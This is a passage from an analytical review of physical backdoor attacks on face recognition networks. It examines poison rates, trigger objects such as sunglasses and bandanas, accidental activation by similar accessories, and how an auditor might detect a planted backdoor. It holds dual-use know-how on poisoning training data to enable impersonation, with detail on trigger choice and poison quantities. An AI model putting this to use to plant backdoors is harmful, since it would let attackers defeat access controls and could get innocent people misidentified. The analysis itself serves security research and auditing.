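
The target's own photographs also raise the success rates of the backdoored models a little. If a tenth of the test photographs show the target, and the model always names them correctly, then an overall success rate of *s* corresponds to this rate among the other nine people:

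$$s'=\frac{s-0.1}{0.9}$$

This barely changes the results for the best objects, which go from 98% to 97.8%. Tape drops from 81% to 79% on DenseNet, and earrings drop from 58% to 53% on ResNet50.

### How success rises with the poison rate

On VGG16, Wenger and colleagues varied the poison rate up to 40%. For the six objects other than earrings, attack success rose quickly and levelled off at 98% or more, while clean accuracy stayed nearly perfect. With earrings, attack success rose slowly. At a poison rate of 40%, it reached only about 80%, and clean accuracy had fallen to about 75%.

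The 15 to 25% that they consider necessary sounds like a lot, but the training set is small. To reach a poison rate of *r* with *n* clean training photographs, an attacker has to add

$$m=\frac{r\,n}{1-r}$$

poisoned ones. With the study's 428 or so clean training photographs, 15% means 76 poisoned photographs and 40% means 285.

In the 2020 version, Wenger and colleagues report that an even lower poisoning rate, 10%, was enough for all six objects to succeed on more than 95% of test photographs. The main set had 320 clean training photographs, so this rate means about 36 poisoned ones, fewer than the 57 edited images that gave Chen and colleagues a success rate of around 90% in 2017. But the 36 poisoned photographs outnumber the target's own 32, whereas in 2017 the target typically had hundreds of genuine pictures.

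### Attackers with less control

In the main experiment, the attacker can add photographs of every person the system knows, each wearing the object. Wenger and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker who controls only part of the data, such as a dishonest worker hired to help collect it. They combined their ten volunteers with 65 people from PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures. The attacker supplied only the volunteers' photographs, a quarter of them poisoned, and the target was one of the public figures. For each object, they trained five VGG16 models with different targets.

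| Object | Attack success, 10 volunteers only | Attack success, 10 volunteers among 75 people |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% |
| Filled-in tattoo | 99% | 99% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% |
| Outline tattoo | 99% | 97% |
| Dots | 100% | 85% |
| White tape | 98% | 68% |

Clean accuracy was between 96% and 100%. The figures for 75 people are also a better measure of impersonation, because the target is never one of the wearers. This removes the tenth of images that would count as successes even if the backdoor did nothing. The sunglasses trigger still worked every time.

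Dots and tape worked less well, and results for dots varied widely between targets, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The same pattern appears in the 2020 version, where dots reached 84% and tape 73%, so it's probably not a fluke of one training run. Wenger and colleagues don't explain it. Tuning may be one cause, because in the 2020 version the researchers searched for the best training settings with ten people but skipped the search with 75 because it took too much computing. That wouldn't explain why sunglasses and the bandana still worked so well, unless those objects are less sensitive to the settings. Earrings, which only the 2020 version tested in this way, fell to between 51% and 64%.

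A few further tests used up to 500 people from FaceScrub, another face dataset. The researchers retrained five layers instead of two to cope with the larger number of people. *Supplementary Materials* reports that the sunglasses and the bandana still succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers report no results at this size for dots or tape, the objects most likely to have failed.

These tests show that the attacker doesn't need access to everybody's photographs, but still has to put pictures of ten other people into a public figure's folder. An automatic process might accept those pictures, but a person who knew the public figure's face would see that they showed someone else.

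### Pasting the object on instead of photographing it

An attacker who asks ten people to pose in a bandana may attract attention, so Wenger and colleagues tried poisoning with edited pictures alone. They photographed the sunglasses and bandana against a blank background, cut them out with software and pasted them onto clean photographs of the volunteers. They then trained models with five targets and poison rates up to 40%, and tested each model on both edited photographs and photographs of people wearing the real object.

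Both kinds of test succeeded, with similar results. The researchers conclude that edited pictures are good enough to replace real ones. In their scenario, an attacker with access to ordinary staff photographs could edit them to make the poisoned images, and wear the real object only at the door.

Chen and colleagues' finding that an attacker also needs real photographs therefore doesn't always hold, but differences between the experiments made the later attack easier. Wenger and colleagues pasted the objects onto photographs of the people who would later wear them, taken with the same phone. The edited pictures in 2017 showed strangers from YouTube. The poison rate was also much lower in 2017, when even 200 poisoned images made up only about 0.03% of the YouTube collection. Edited pictures of the eventual wearers can clearly replace real photographs, but it remains open whether edited pictures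 of other people can too.

The result also covers only sunglasses and a bandana, two large objects that are easy to paste on convincingly and that performed well in every other test. It doesn't show that a pasted tattoo would work as well.

### Poor images and video

Wenger and colleagues blurred the test photographs, compressed them or added random noise to imitate cameras in use, which may be out of focus or send heavily compressed pictures. They did not change the training data. Attack success with sunglasses and the bandana stayed high even where clean accuracy fell visibly, but with some of the smaller objects the two declined together. The backdoor may have kept working better than ordinary recognition because a bandana is still a large patch of colour after blurring, while the details that distinguish one face from another are harder to make out.

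In the 2020 version, Wenger and colleagues interpreted similar tests as less favorable to the attacker. They found that noise harmed attacks with tape and tattoos more than it harmed ordinary recognition. They expected most objects except the bandana to fail on poor images, unless the system rejected such images and asked for better ones. They also brightened and darkened the test photographs with editing software, which made little difference. None of these tests included a real change of light, which moves shadows and puts reflections on sunglasses.

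In the most realistic test, the researchers filmed volunteers from the study wearing the bandana. They used a different phone, an iPhone 11, and a location that didn't appear in the training photographs. Software then cropped still images of the faces from the video. *Supplementary Materials* reports that the backdoored model identified 95% of these images as the target. The backdoor therefore did not depend on the original phone or backgrounds, which a test on still photographs from the same sessions could not have shown.

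The researchers describe these as a few small experiments and don't say how many volunteers, videos or stills they used. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so a thousand stills from videos of two or three people would be much weaker evidence than a thousand separate photographs.

### The same people in training and in testing

The study's main limitation is that the same volunteers wear the same object in both the poisoned training photographs and the test photographs. At a poison rate of 25%, the training set contains on average 14 photographs of each volunteer wearing the object, labelled with the target's name. The test photographs are different ones, but may come from the same session.

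A model could pass this test by learning ten separate associations, one between each volunteer's face with a bandana and the target, instead of a general rule that anyone wearing the bandana is the target. The general rule is simpler and may well be what the networks learned, but the experiment doesn't show which they learned. To find out, the researchers would have had to leave one volunteer out of the poisoned photographs and then test the object on that person.

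None of the additional tests solves this problem. The collections with 75 and 500 people add more names to the model, but the same ten volunteers wear the objects. The edited pictures and the video also show the volunteers' faces. Using ten targets in the main experiment changes only whose name the model gives.

Unlike the later study, Chen and colleagues kept the test wearer's face out of the training data in 2017. This difference, along with the later study's larger share of poisoned photographs, may explain part of the gap between their mixed results with real glasses and the later figures of 98% and more. The high figures apply to an insider who plans to wear the object and can add photographs of their own face to the training set. They don't measure how often the attack would work for an accomplice who was never in the poisoned photographs and first puts on the same bandana at the door.

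## Why objects on the face worked and earrings did not

Earrings gave poor results on all three networks. The reason matters for judging the threat, because earrings attract so little attention. To find it, Wenger and colleagues considered each object's size, appearance and location. They concluded that location determines whether a trigger works, and that triggers fail when they are not on the face. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, because some networks did learn to respond to objects off the face, but those networks also misidentified many people who wore no object.

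### Size and the choice of earrings

The earrings' small size seemed unlikely to explain their failure, because the two temporary tattoos were about as small and succeeded on at least 95% of photographs.

In the 2020 version, Wenger and colleagues tested black, yellow and sparkly earrings on several networks that differed in design or in the set of faces they were first trained on. Averaged over these networks, all three pairs did worse than sunglasses. The earrings had attack success rates of 70 to 77% and clean accuracies of 72 to 83%, compared with 93% and 99% for sunglasses. Two other objects on the face scored closer to the earrings. The tape's attack success rate was 77%, the same as the black earrings', and the dots' clean accuracy was 82%, slightly below the yellow earrings'. On these networks, then, the earrings were at the weak end of the range but not clearly separate from the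 other objects.

### Which parts of the picture the networks used

The first direct evidence comes from class activation maps, which show how much each region of a picture contributes to the network's answer. The last convolutional layers of a network turn the picture into a stack of coarse grids. Each grid records how strongly one learned feature appears at each place. In the simplest design, the network averages every grid and then adds up the averages, with a separate set of weights for each name. A class activation map applies the same weights before the averaging:

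$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c\,f_k(x,y)$$

Here *f_k(x, y)* is the strength of feature *k* at one place in the grid, and *w_k^c* is the weight of that feature for the name *c*. The average of *M_c* over the grid is the score for that name, apart from a constant, so a high value means that part of the picture raised the score. Suppose a network has two features, with weights of 0.5 and −0.1 for Dana. If their strengths are 4 and 1 at the eyes, *M_c* is 1.9 there. If they are 0 and 2 at the ear, *M_c* is −0.2 there. The map is then bright around the eyes and dark at the ear.

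For a model with an earring backdoor, the map was bright on the facial features whether or not the person wore the earrings. Wenger and colleagues infer that objects off the face are unlikely to affect the model's answer. The map supports this less than it seems to, because the earrings would hardly show up on it if the model had largely failed to learn them for any reason. Their remark that clean models had similar maps is more informative. These networks identified people from the middle of the picture before anyone poisoned them, and an attacker who uses earrings has to change that, though the maps can't show how hard it is to do.

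The important region also differs from person to person. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, made similar maps for a clean ResNet50 trained on ten other volunteers. The map was bright around the eyes for one volunteer and centred on the right cheek for another. Sunglasses made the network much less certain about the first person than about the second. An object on the face can therefore help the attacker by adding evidence for the target and by hiding evidence for the wearer, while earrings can only add evidence for the target. But hiding the wearer's features can't be essential, since dots and outline tattoos worked despite covering very little skin.

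### Moving the earring and swapping the positions

To test location directly, Wenger and colleagues used editing software to put a black earring at different angles and distances from the centre of the face. For each position they trained three models with different target identities, using the earring in that position as the trigger. The average attack success rate fell as the earring moved away from the centre.

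This comparison is cleaner than earrings against tattoos because only the position changes, but it has two limits. Wenger and colleagues report attack success for each position but not clean accuracy, which matters a good deal in the results below. The earring was also in the same place during training and testing. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, point out that researchers had evaluated earlier backdoors in face recognition with identical triggers at both stages. The experiment therefore measures which positions a network can learn, not how well a backdoor works once the object slips. Intermediate positions such as the forehead and chin, where another group placed stickers in 2021, would be the natural place to test this.

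Wenger and colleagues then used editing software to move the earring to the middle of the face. They moved the sunglasses and the bandana, which they count as in the middle of the face, to the neck. They trained new models for each placement. The results, in percentages, were as follows.

| Network | Object | On face: attack | On face: clean | Off face: attack | Off face: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
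| VGG16 | Earrings | 99 | 100 | 69 | 91 |
| VGG16 | Bandana | 98 | 100 | 72 | 93 |
| VGG16 | Sunglasses | 99 | 100 | 81 | 90 |
| ResNet50 | Earrings | 98 | 85 | 58 | 88 |
| ResNet50 | Bandana | 99 | 100 | 88 | 66 |
| ResNet50 | Sunglasses | 100 | 100 | 73 | 78 |
| DenseNet | Earrings | 100 | 93 | 86 | 63 |
| DenseNet | Bandana | 98 | 94 | 95 | 64 |
| DenseNet | Sunglasses | 95 | 98 | 100 | 82 |

The VGG16 results are strong evidence that location matters. The earring's success rate rose from 69% at the ear to 99% in the middle of the face, and clean accuracy rose from 91% to 100%. Part of that gain might come from the editing, since a pasted earring looks the same in every picture and a real one doesn't. But the sunglasses and the bandana lost 18 and 26 points when they moved to the neck, and their size and appearance stayed the same, so neither can explain the drop. The earring's success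 on the face is also better evidence than the comparison with tattoos that its small size wasn't the problem at the ear.

### Did the off-face objects really fail?

The attack success rates on DenseNet don't fit Wenger and colleagues' statement that the other two networks led to similar conclusions. With the sunglasses at the neck, the attack worked on every photograph, compared with 95% when they were over the eyes. The bandana reached 95% at the neck, three points less than on the face. By attack success alone, these two objects at the neck would be among the best triggers in the study.

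What did suffer was recognition of ordinary faces. Clean accuracy on DenseNet fell to 82% with the sunglasses at the neck and to 64% with the bandana there. This raises the possibility that the network hadn't learned the objects at all and simply gave the target's name to a great many people. The published figures are enough to check. Suppose the test set contains equal numbers of photographs of each of the ten volunteers, and let *A* be the clean accuracy. The target's own photographs are a tenth of the total. At worst, every mistake on the other people's photographs goes to the target as well. So without any object in the picture,

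$$\text{share identified as the target}\;\le\;0.1+(1-A)$$

For the bandana on DenseNet, the limit is 0.1 + 0.36, or 46%, but the share was 95% with the bandana at the neck. For the sunglasses, the limit is 28% and the share was 100%; for the earrings, the limit is 47% and the share was 86%. The network was clearly responding to something in the pictures with the objects, most likely the objects themselves. Even in the weakest case in the table, earrings on ResNet50, the share rose from at most 22% to 58%. The network learned the trigger at least partly in all nine off-face combinations.

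Still, Wenger and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model also keeps identifying ordinary faces correctly, and their conclusion holds by that standard. No off-face combination reached 90% on both measures, while eight of the nine on-face combinations reached at least 93% on both.

In these results, the networks could not learn an off-face object well without becoming worse at ordinary recognition. Whether clean accuracy or attack success suffered more depended on the network. Averaged over the three off-face objects, VGG16 kept a clean accuracy of 91% but had an attack success rate of only 74%. DenseNet had an attack success rate of 94% and a clean accuracy of 70%. ResNet50 did badly on both, with 73% and 77%.

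The training settings may explain some of this. Wenger and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for VGG16, 0.0001 for ResNet50 and 0.01 for DenseNet. DenseNet's much larger training steps may have made it fit the poisoned photographs more closely at the expense of the clean ones. But the networks also differ in design, and a learning rate that is high for one may be moderate for another, so we can't tell from these results whether the learning rate or the design is responsible. Testing one network with a neck bandana at several learning rates would help to settle this.

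The layers that Wenger and colleagues left unchanged probably pass on little information about earrings or scarves, much as VGG-Face's did with glasses in 2017. Retraining more of the network, including its earlier layers, might also let it learn an earring trigger with less damage. The swap test doesn't rule this out, so the claim that off-face triggers fail is safest for models adapted from an existing face network in the same way.

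### How a trigger that is hard to learn damages the model

Wenger and colleagues attribute the damage to a mistaken association. When the network can't easily link the wrong labels to the earrings, it links them to facial features in the poisoned photographs instead. Some of these features also appear in ordinary photographs, so the network gives the target's name to people who are wearing nothing unusual.

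It is worth working out why this should happen, because an object that the network couldn't detect at all would do surprisingly little harm. Take Marek and Dana from the invented office, but suppose the system has only ten users and the trigger is a pair of earrings. There are *n* clean training photographs and *m* poisoned ones, spread evenly over the ten people. If the network gets no information about the earrings, it can't distinguish Marek's clean photographs, which have his own name on them, from his poisoned ones, which have Dana's. The share of his photographs with Dana's name is

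$$\frac{m/10}{n/10+m/10}=\frac{m}{n+m}=r$$

which is simply the poison rate. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities match these shares, so at a poison rate of 25% the best it can do is to give Dana a probability of 25% and Marek 75%. It would still identify Marek correctly, with or without earrings. The attack would fail, and clean accuracy would be almost perfect.

A network with enough parameters can reduce the loss further than these averages allow by finding anything that separates Marek's 14 or so poisoned photographs from his 43 clean ones. If he is squinting in several of the poisoned ones because he was standing in the sun, the network learns to treat a squint as evidence for Dana, and it labels a new photograph of Marek squinting without earrings as Dana. These accidental clues are unnecessary when the trigger is clear and reliable, such as sunglasses over the eyes,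 but they can still reduce the loss when the trigger is faint.

This also fits the effect of the poison rate. At 25%, accidental clues have to overcome a starting advantage of 75 to 25 in Marek's favour. At 40%, the advantage is only 60 to 40, so weaker clues are enough. Clean accuracy with the earrings had fallen to about 75% at that rate.

To support their account, Wenger and colleagues plot which identities the network chose when it misidentified clean photographs, for five different targets. Many of the mistakes went to the target, as the account predicts, but there is a simpler possible explanation. At a poison rate of 25%, the target's name is on about 186 of the 571 training photographs, roughly a third, so a network that is unsure will tend to choose it. This imbalance can explain where the mistakes went, but not why there were so many, because the same imbalance produced hardly any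 mistakes when the volunteers wore sunglasses over their eyes. The plot also doesn't identify the facial features that supposedly caused the mistakes. A more direct test would be to alter those features in clean photographs and see whether the network's answer changed.

ResNet50's clean accuracy in the swap test doesn't fit this account well. When the earring was in the middle of the face, ResNet50 learned it almost perfectly, with an attack success rate of 98%. Under this account, clean accuracy should have recovered too, but it was 85%, three points lower than with the earring at the ear. The dots and tattoos had also lowered ResNet50's clean accuracy, so the object's size seems to matter for this network even when the object is on the face. But white tape, which is also fairly small, did little harm, so size can't be the whole explanation.

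### Cropping, alignment and the edge of the face

A complete face recognition system crops and straightens each face before passing it to the recognition network, so an object outside the crop has no effect on the network. DenseNet could only have reached 100% with sunglasses at the neck if the images included the neck, which a tight crop would exclude. If the system crops its training photographs the same way, the poisoned ones also lose the object and become ordinary portraits with the wrong name, so the network can't learn the trigger.

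Wenger and colleagues used cropped faces in their video test, but with the bandana in its usual position on the face. They report no equivalent test with earrings or objects at the neck, for which cropping would matter most.

Earrings are a borderline case, because the ears may lie just inside or just outside the crop. Even when they are inside, the shifted and rotated copies in the training set probably made earrings harder to learn. The shifts were up to 10% of the picture's width or height, and the rotations up to 30 degrees. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a shift of 10% is about 22 pixels, enough to push an object near the edge partly or wholly out of the frame. Rotation has a larger effect on objects far from the centre. If the picture turns about its centre by an angle *θ*, an object at distance *d* from the centre moves by

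$$2d\sin(\theta/2)$$

Rotating a picture by 30 degrees moves an object 20 pixels from the centre by about 10 pixels, and one 100 pixels from the centre by about 52. A mid-face earring therefore stays in nearly the same place in every copy, while an earring at the ear appears in many different places and is sometimes missing. A copy without the earring is again just a face with the wrong name, which could contribute to the damage. Wenger and colleagues don't discuss this. Training without the shifted and rotated copies would show how much of the location effect comes from the networks' reliance on the face and how much from the way the pictures were prepared.

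Other studies also found earrings to be weak triggers, but their results don't show a sharp divide between objects on and off the face. Dao and colleagues cropped every photograph with a face detector and tested a harder attack, in which the poisoned images have correct labels and don't show the object. With one of their methods and two pairs of wearer and target, earrings succeeded on only 10.8% and 1.6% of photographs. A hat, which they also class as off the face, succeeded on 62.8% and 19.7%, although the second figure varied greatly between runs. A headband, which they class as on the face, succeeded on 8.3% and 0%. The hat may have done better than earrings because part of it can remain inside the crop and it covers far more of the picture. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) also gives a red hat as an example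 of a trigger.

There is also some evidence that the region around the eyes works best. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) found it the most suitable of the areas it compared, though the paper tested a computer-optimised pattern, which is quite different from an ordinary pair of sunglasses, on a system that compares faces with enrolled photographs. A standard face detector and two commercial services still found the disguised faces at a high rate in its tests, although covering the eyes could in principle stop the software from finding a face at all and so end the attack before recognition began.

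## Similar objects that set off the backdoor by accident

The experiments so far used the attacker's own bandana or sunglasses. Many people uninvolved in an attack also wear bandanas and sunglasses, or hats and headbands that look somewhat like them. Wenger and colleagues tested whether these items activate the backdoor by accident. The items often did when the trigger was a bandana. When it was sunglasses, the result depended on whether anyone in the clean training photographs wore eyeglasses.

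### Why a worn object is a less exact key

A digital trigger can be identical, pixel for pixel, in every poisoned image and every test image, so a network can memorise it. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* argues that memorising isn't enough for a real object, because its shape, size, position, lighting and colour vary between photographs, so the network has to generalise. A network that responds to a bandana when it is creased, tilted or in shadow has learned something broader than one bandana, and other pieces of cloth may also set off the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes newer attacks that build in tolerance for changes in scale, rotation and lighting. That tolerance might also make accidents more common.

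A worn trigger is also more likely to appear by chance than a digital trigger such as a block of random pixels, because shops sell thousands of objects that resemble any given accessory. Wenger and colleagues call physical objects "less unique" than digital triggers and consider false activation a weakness that only physical backdoors have.

For the attacker, the main danger is discovery. Suppose the trigger in the invented office is a bandana, and the backdoor also fires for half of all woolly hats. If six of the 20 employees arrive in hats on a cold morning, there will be three extra entries for Dana in the door log. Wenger and colleagues point out that the owner might become suspicious even earlier, while training or checking the model, and then look for the backdoor and remove it. An inexact trigger is also harder to keep secret. Chen and colleagues wanted a trigger that other attackers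 couldn't use without knowing what it was, but anyone might stumble on a backdoor that responds to most headwear.

Accidental triggering can also harm the people wearing the hats. At an office door, it only lets them into rooms they shouldn't enter, but if the target identity is somebody on a watchlist, a guard may stop them. Attack success rate does not count these accidents because it covers only photographs with the intended trigger.

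### The test with 26 accessories

Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 common accessories, including headbands, hats, eyeglasses, masks, scarves and jewellery, in various colours and patterns. They gave these photographs to models with a bandana backdoor and models with a sunglasses backdoor, and counted how often each accessory activated the backdoor.

More than half of the 26 accessories set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and headbands and hats had very high rates. The sunglasses backdoor had an average rate of about 20% across all 26. The bandana's average must have been at least about 27%, which is what it would be if 14 accessories had rates of 50% and the rest had rates of zero. The bandana was therefore the less exact trigger.

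The researchers then tested the sunglasses backdoor with 15 other pairs of sunglasses. Fourteen had a false activation rate of zero. The researchers seem to have left out the target's own photographs, since a model that recognised the target in sunglasses would otherwise have had a rate above zero.

If the published rates for the 26 accessories are averages over all ten targets, as in the main experiment, ordinary mistakes can't explain them. Averaging limits the effect of mistakes, as it does for the clean models' 10% baseline. Each wrong answer can match only one of the nine targets other than the wearer, so even a clean model that misidentified everybody would average one in nine, or 11%. That is below the sunglasses backdoor's 20% and far below the bandana backdoor's rates. Dao and colleagues later saw accidental activations with other volunteers and accessories, so the problem isn't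 confined to this group.

Wenger and colleagues chose the bandana and sunglasses for this test because both worked well as triggers and resemble many everyday accessories. They didn't test the dots, tattoos or white tape. Those look less like ordinary accessories, although a sticking plaster might be mistaken for the tape.

### The three volunteers who wore eyeglasses

Fourteen of the 15 other pairs of sunglasses did not set off the backdoor, while the mixed accessories set it off 20% of the time on average. This seems odd at first, because a scarf looks much less like the trigger than another pair of sunglasses does. Wenger and colleagues traced the difference to the clean training data, in which three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses. They removed those three people and trained new models on the other seven.

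| Backdoor object | People in the training data | 15 other pairs of sunglasses | 26 other accessories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandana | Ten, three of them in eyeglasses | Not reported | More than half of them above 50% |
| Sunglasses | Ten, three of them in eyeglasses | 14 pairs at 0%, one above 0% | About 20% on average |
| Sunglasses | Seven, none in eyeglasses | All 15 pairs at 100% | Above 50% on average |

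All 15 pairs now activated the backdoor every time, so any sunglasses would probably have worked, not just the attacker's.

A much simplified network shows how this can happen. In the invented office, every poisoned photograph shows green-framed glasses and so has two features: something across the eyes, and the colour green. Let *a* and *b* be 1 if a photograph has these features and 0 if it doesn't, and let the network add *w_a a* + *w_b b* to Dana's score. If both features are absent from all the clean photographs, only the poisoned ones affect the two weights, and the slope of the total loss *L* is the same for both:

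$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_a}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_b}=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}(1-p_j)$$

Here *p_j* is the probability of Dana on poisoned photograph *j*. Because the slopes are equal, each training step raises both weights by the same amount. If they start at zero and their sum reaches 8, each is 4.

Suppose that the network scores Ines's face at 3 for her own name and, without glasses, at 0 for Dana's, and that all other names score too low to matter. When Ines puts on the green glasses, Dana's name leads by 5 points and gets a probability of 99%. When she puts on black ones, Dana's name still leads by 1 point and gets 73%, so the backdoor fires for the wrong glasses. The training set had no photographs that would have trained the network to treat the two pairs differently.

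Suppose the training set also includes correctly labeled photographs of a colleague in black glasses. A high *w_a* makes the network mistake this colleague for Dana, which raises the loss, so training lowers *w_a*, perhaps to −1, and raises *w_b* to 9. Green glasses still add 8 points to Dana's score, but black ones now subtract 1. When Ines wears black glasses, the probability that the network identifies her as Dana falls to about 2%.

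The volunteers' photographs fit this account. A model learns to distinguish two objects only if its training data contain both, with different labels. The poisoned photographs showed sunglasses and were labeled with the target's name, while the three volunteers' photographs showed eyeglasses and were labeled with their own names. The eyeglasses kept most other sunglasses from setting off the backdoor, so the similar object apparently doesn't have to be an exact match, but it does have to be of a related kind. The bandana models had the same three eyeglass wearers in their clean data, and hats and headbands still set off the backdoor.

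Besides reducing the number of eyeglasses, removing three people leaves fewer clean photographs and only seven names to choose from, and either might encourage false activation. It would have been better to remove three volunteers without eyeglasses, or to photograph the same three with their glasses off. Still, it's hard to see how a shorter list of names alone could raise the false activation rate for 14 pairs of sunglasses from 0% to 100%.

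A model with a false activation rate of zero may also still misidentify the wearer. If eyeglasses appear on only three people, a network can learn to treat them as evidence for those three, and might name one of them when Ines puts on an unfamiliar pair. That error wouldn't count as a false activation. Wenger and colleagues don't report which names the models gave.

### The 0% of 2017

Chen and colleagues found that the wrong glasses never activated the backdoor, and in illustrating the attack, they wrote that a different pair "will not trigger the backdoor". Their measurements may have been correct, but the later test suggests that this result depended on who was in their training data.

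They don't report how many of their 1,283 people wore glasses, but even one in twenty would be 64 people and some 30,000 images, all correctly labelled. In the later study, three eyeglass wearers were enough to bring 14 of 15 pairs down to zero, so a zero is about what one would expect with many more glasses in the clean data. Removing the people in glasses from the YouTube faces and retraining would test this explanation.

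The size of the collection may also have helped. Wenger and colleagues' small training sets biased unsure networks towards the target's name. With 1,283 equally sampled names, the target had no such advantage, so a vague resemblance to the trigger would rarely be enough to rank the target first.

The wrong objects that Chen and colleagues tested in 2017 also favored the attacker. For the backdoors with glasses, they tried other reading glasses and sunglasses, kinds of object that their clean data probably contained. They don't report trying hats, masks or scarves. If Wenger and colleagues had tested only other sunglasses on their ten-person models, they too would have reported almost no false activation and missed the 20% average for the other accessories. A large dataset doesn't guarantee that the wrong accessory will fail to set off a backdoor either. Raj and colleagues used the same YouTube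 faces and DeepID network as Chen and colleagues, and found that accessories other than the intended one could set off their backdoors.

The 2017 figure is therefore best read as a result about glasses in a training set that probably contained many pairs. It doesn't support the general claim that a backdoor responds only to the attacker's own pair, and it would be unreliable for predicting results in a small office where nobody wears glasses.

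### Adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects

An attacker might be able to make the trigger more exact by supplying clean photographs of similar objects. Wenger and colleagues tested this with the bandana. They photographed volunteers in five other bandanas, labelled the photographs with the wearers' real names and added them to the training data. They then retrained the bandana models for every target and repeated the test with the 26 accessories.

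False activation fell a great deal but didn't disappear. The simplified network suggests that this is because photographs of other bandanas teach the model that cloth on the head isn't enough to set off the backdoor, but teach it little about masks or necklaces. Five bandanas also can't represent every colour and pattern that people wear. *Supplementary Materials* gives the false activation rates after retraining but not the attack success rate, so it isn't clear whether retraining made the intended bandana less reliable as a trigger.

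Wenger and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs an object unusual enough to avoid setting off the backdoor by accident but common enough not to attract attention. These aims conflict. White tape on the cheek may be rare, but people will notice it, and if a bandana is ordinary enough to go unnoticed, other people may wear one too.

The owner faces a trade-off too. If the model contains a backdoor, training on clean photographs with many kinds of accessory should protect innocent people from setting it off, but it also prevents some of the accidents that would have revealed it. A varied training set is still good practice, but the owner can't then take the absence of strange errors as a sign that the model is safe.

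### What an auditor can do with this

False activation gives an auditor a chance to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The auditor can photograph several people in many ordinary accessories and check whether the model keeps giving the same wrong name. With the bandana backdoor this would hardly have failed. If an auditor had picked five of the 26 accessories at random, the probability of missing all of those with a rate above 50% would have been at most

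$$\binom{12}{5}\Big/\binom{26}{5}=\frac{792}{65{,}780}\approx 1.2\%$$

The choice of test accessories matters. An auditor who suspected sunglasses and tried the 15 other pairs on the ten-person model would have seen a reaction to only one. Hats, scarves and masks would have been more informative, even though they look less like the trigger. It makes sense to focus on kinds of accessory that are rare or missing in the clean training data, because the model has had the least training in ignoring them.

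The auditor should then give the same photographs to a clean model, because accessories can cause errors that favour one person even without a backdoor. Dao and colleagues found that when the target wore eyeglasses in the ordinary training photographs, the model identified other people wearing sunglasses as the target 26% of the time, although no trigger images had been added. Raj and colleagues' automated search flagged half of the clean networks at one setting. If a hat makes both models output "Dana", the cause is probably something about Dana's photographs. If it affects only the suspect model, the auditor has a reason to look through the images under Dana's name.

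Getting a clean model may be the hard part. If the auditor trains one on the same folder of photographs, it will contain the same backdoor, and the two models will give the same results. The auditor needs photographs from a source that the suspected attacker couldn't reach, preferably of the same people. The mix of glasses and hats must also be about the same, since three pairs of eyeglasses were enough to change the result.

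## 2021: turned heads, changing light and the number of poisoned photographs

A backdoor can fail to respond to its own trigger because the trigger's appearance changes. A black square on someone's forehead looks narrower when the head turns, darker in shade and smaller from across the room. Xue, He and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021). Their attacks succeeded on more than nine photographs in ten under good conditions. Under difficult conditions, they succeeded on only about one in ten, or about eight in ten if software had varied the poisoned photographs during training. The attacks used only about 50 poisoned photographs, or 0.5% of the training set, which looks hard to reconcile with the 15 to 25% that Wenger and colleagues considered necessary.

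### Small changes to the trigger

Pasquini and Böhme had already studied such changes one at a time in 2020. They used a published face classifier that could identify 2,622 people and in which other researchers had planted a backdoor. The trigger was a square pattern, computer-generated for that network. Pasquini and Böhme rotated, shifted, resized, recoloured or partly covered the square before blending it into photographs. They did not make these changes to the faces.

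With the original square, the model gave the target's name to 89% of photographs of people it was trained to recognise and to nearly all photographs of other people. Moving the square or covering part of it weakened the attack most. Shrinking it weakened the attack more than enlarging it, and sharpening or softening it made almost no difference. A few changes helped the attack, such as higher contrast or a shift towards the centre of the picture. The attack recovered a little whenever the shift was a multiple of eight pixels, perhaps because JPEG compression divides pictures into blocks of eight by eight pixels.

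They found no imperceptible change that cut the attack's success rate below half, and called the attack "somewhat robust". The 2021 paper *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* argues that a backdoor trained on a trigger with a fixed position and appearance weakens when either changes. The two conclusions are compatible because the first covers only imperceptible changes, while turning one's head makes a visible change.

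Eight volunteers then held a printed copy of the square beside their faces, in positions marked on a webcam picture. The success rates were similar to those with a pasted square in the same positions, but the model was generally less confident. For one volunteer, confidence was lower even with the square in its original position, and for another only after the square had moved. A system that requires a minimum confidence, such as the 0.85 that Chen and colleagues used, might reject some of these successful attacks. The model had also not been trained on the volunteers' faces, which was the easier case for the attacker in the tests with pasted squares.

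Their results also show that success rates on poor photographs can include apparent successes that the trigger didn't cause. In some pictures the square didn't touch the face, apparently mostly because the face was small. A clean model recognised only 54% of the faces the square missed, compared with 97 or 98% of the others. Even with no square in the picture, the backdoored model gave the target's name to 32% of the faces in this group, because it tended to name the target when it couldn't identify a face.

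### A square, a triangle and a pair of glasses

Xue and colleagues picked 100 people at random from the YouTube collection used in 2017 and used 100 training photographs and 20 test photographs of each. They retrained the last three layers of a 16-layer VGGFace network on these people, and the clean model was 96.33% accurate. They describe the network as pretrained on ImageNet, which contains pictures of objects and animals, although VGGFace is normally trained on faces. If the description is right, the unchanged layers may have detected a black square more readily than layers trained only to tell people apart.

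The triggers were a black square measuring 6 by 6 cm, a black triangle and a pair of black-framed glasses. Xue and colleagues put the square on the forehead or the chin, and the triangle on the forehead. They write that they pasted the glasses on the forehead too. If that is literally true, their results for glasses don't describe glasses worn over the eyes.

The researchers photographed the triggers on real faces in "simple" scenes, where nothing hindered the camera, and in "complex" ones. They don't list the conditions in the complex scenes, but they set out to overcome turned and tilted heads, distance, lighting and camera noise. Each setting had 20 photographs, and they trained models for five different targets.

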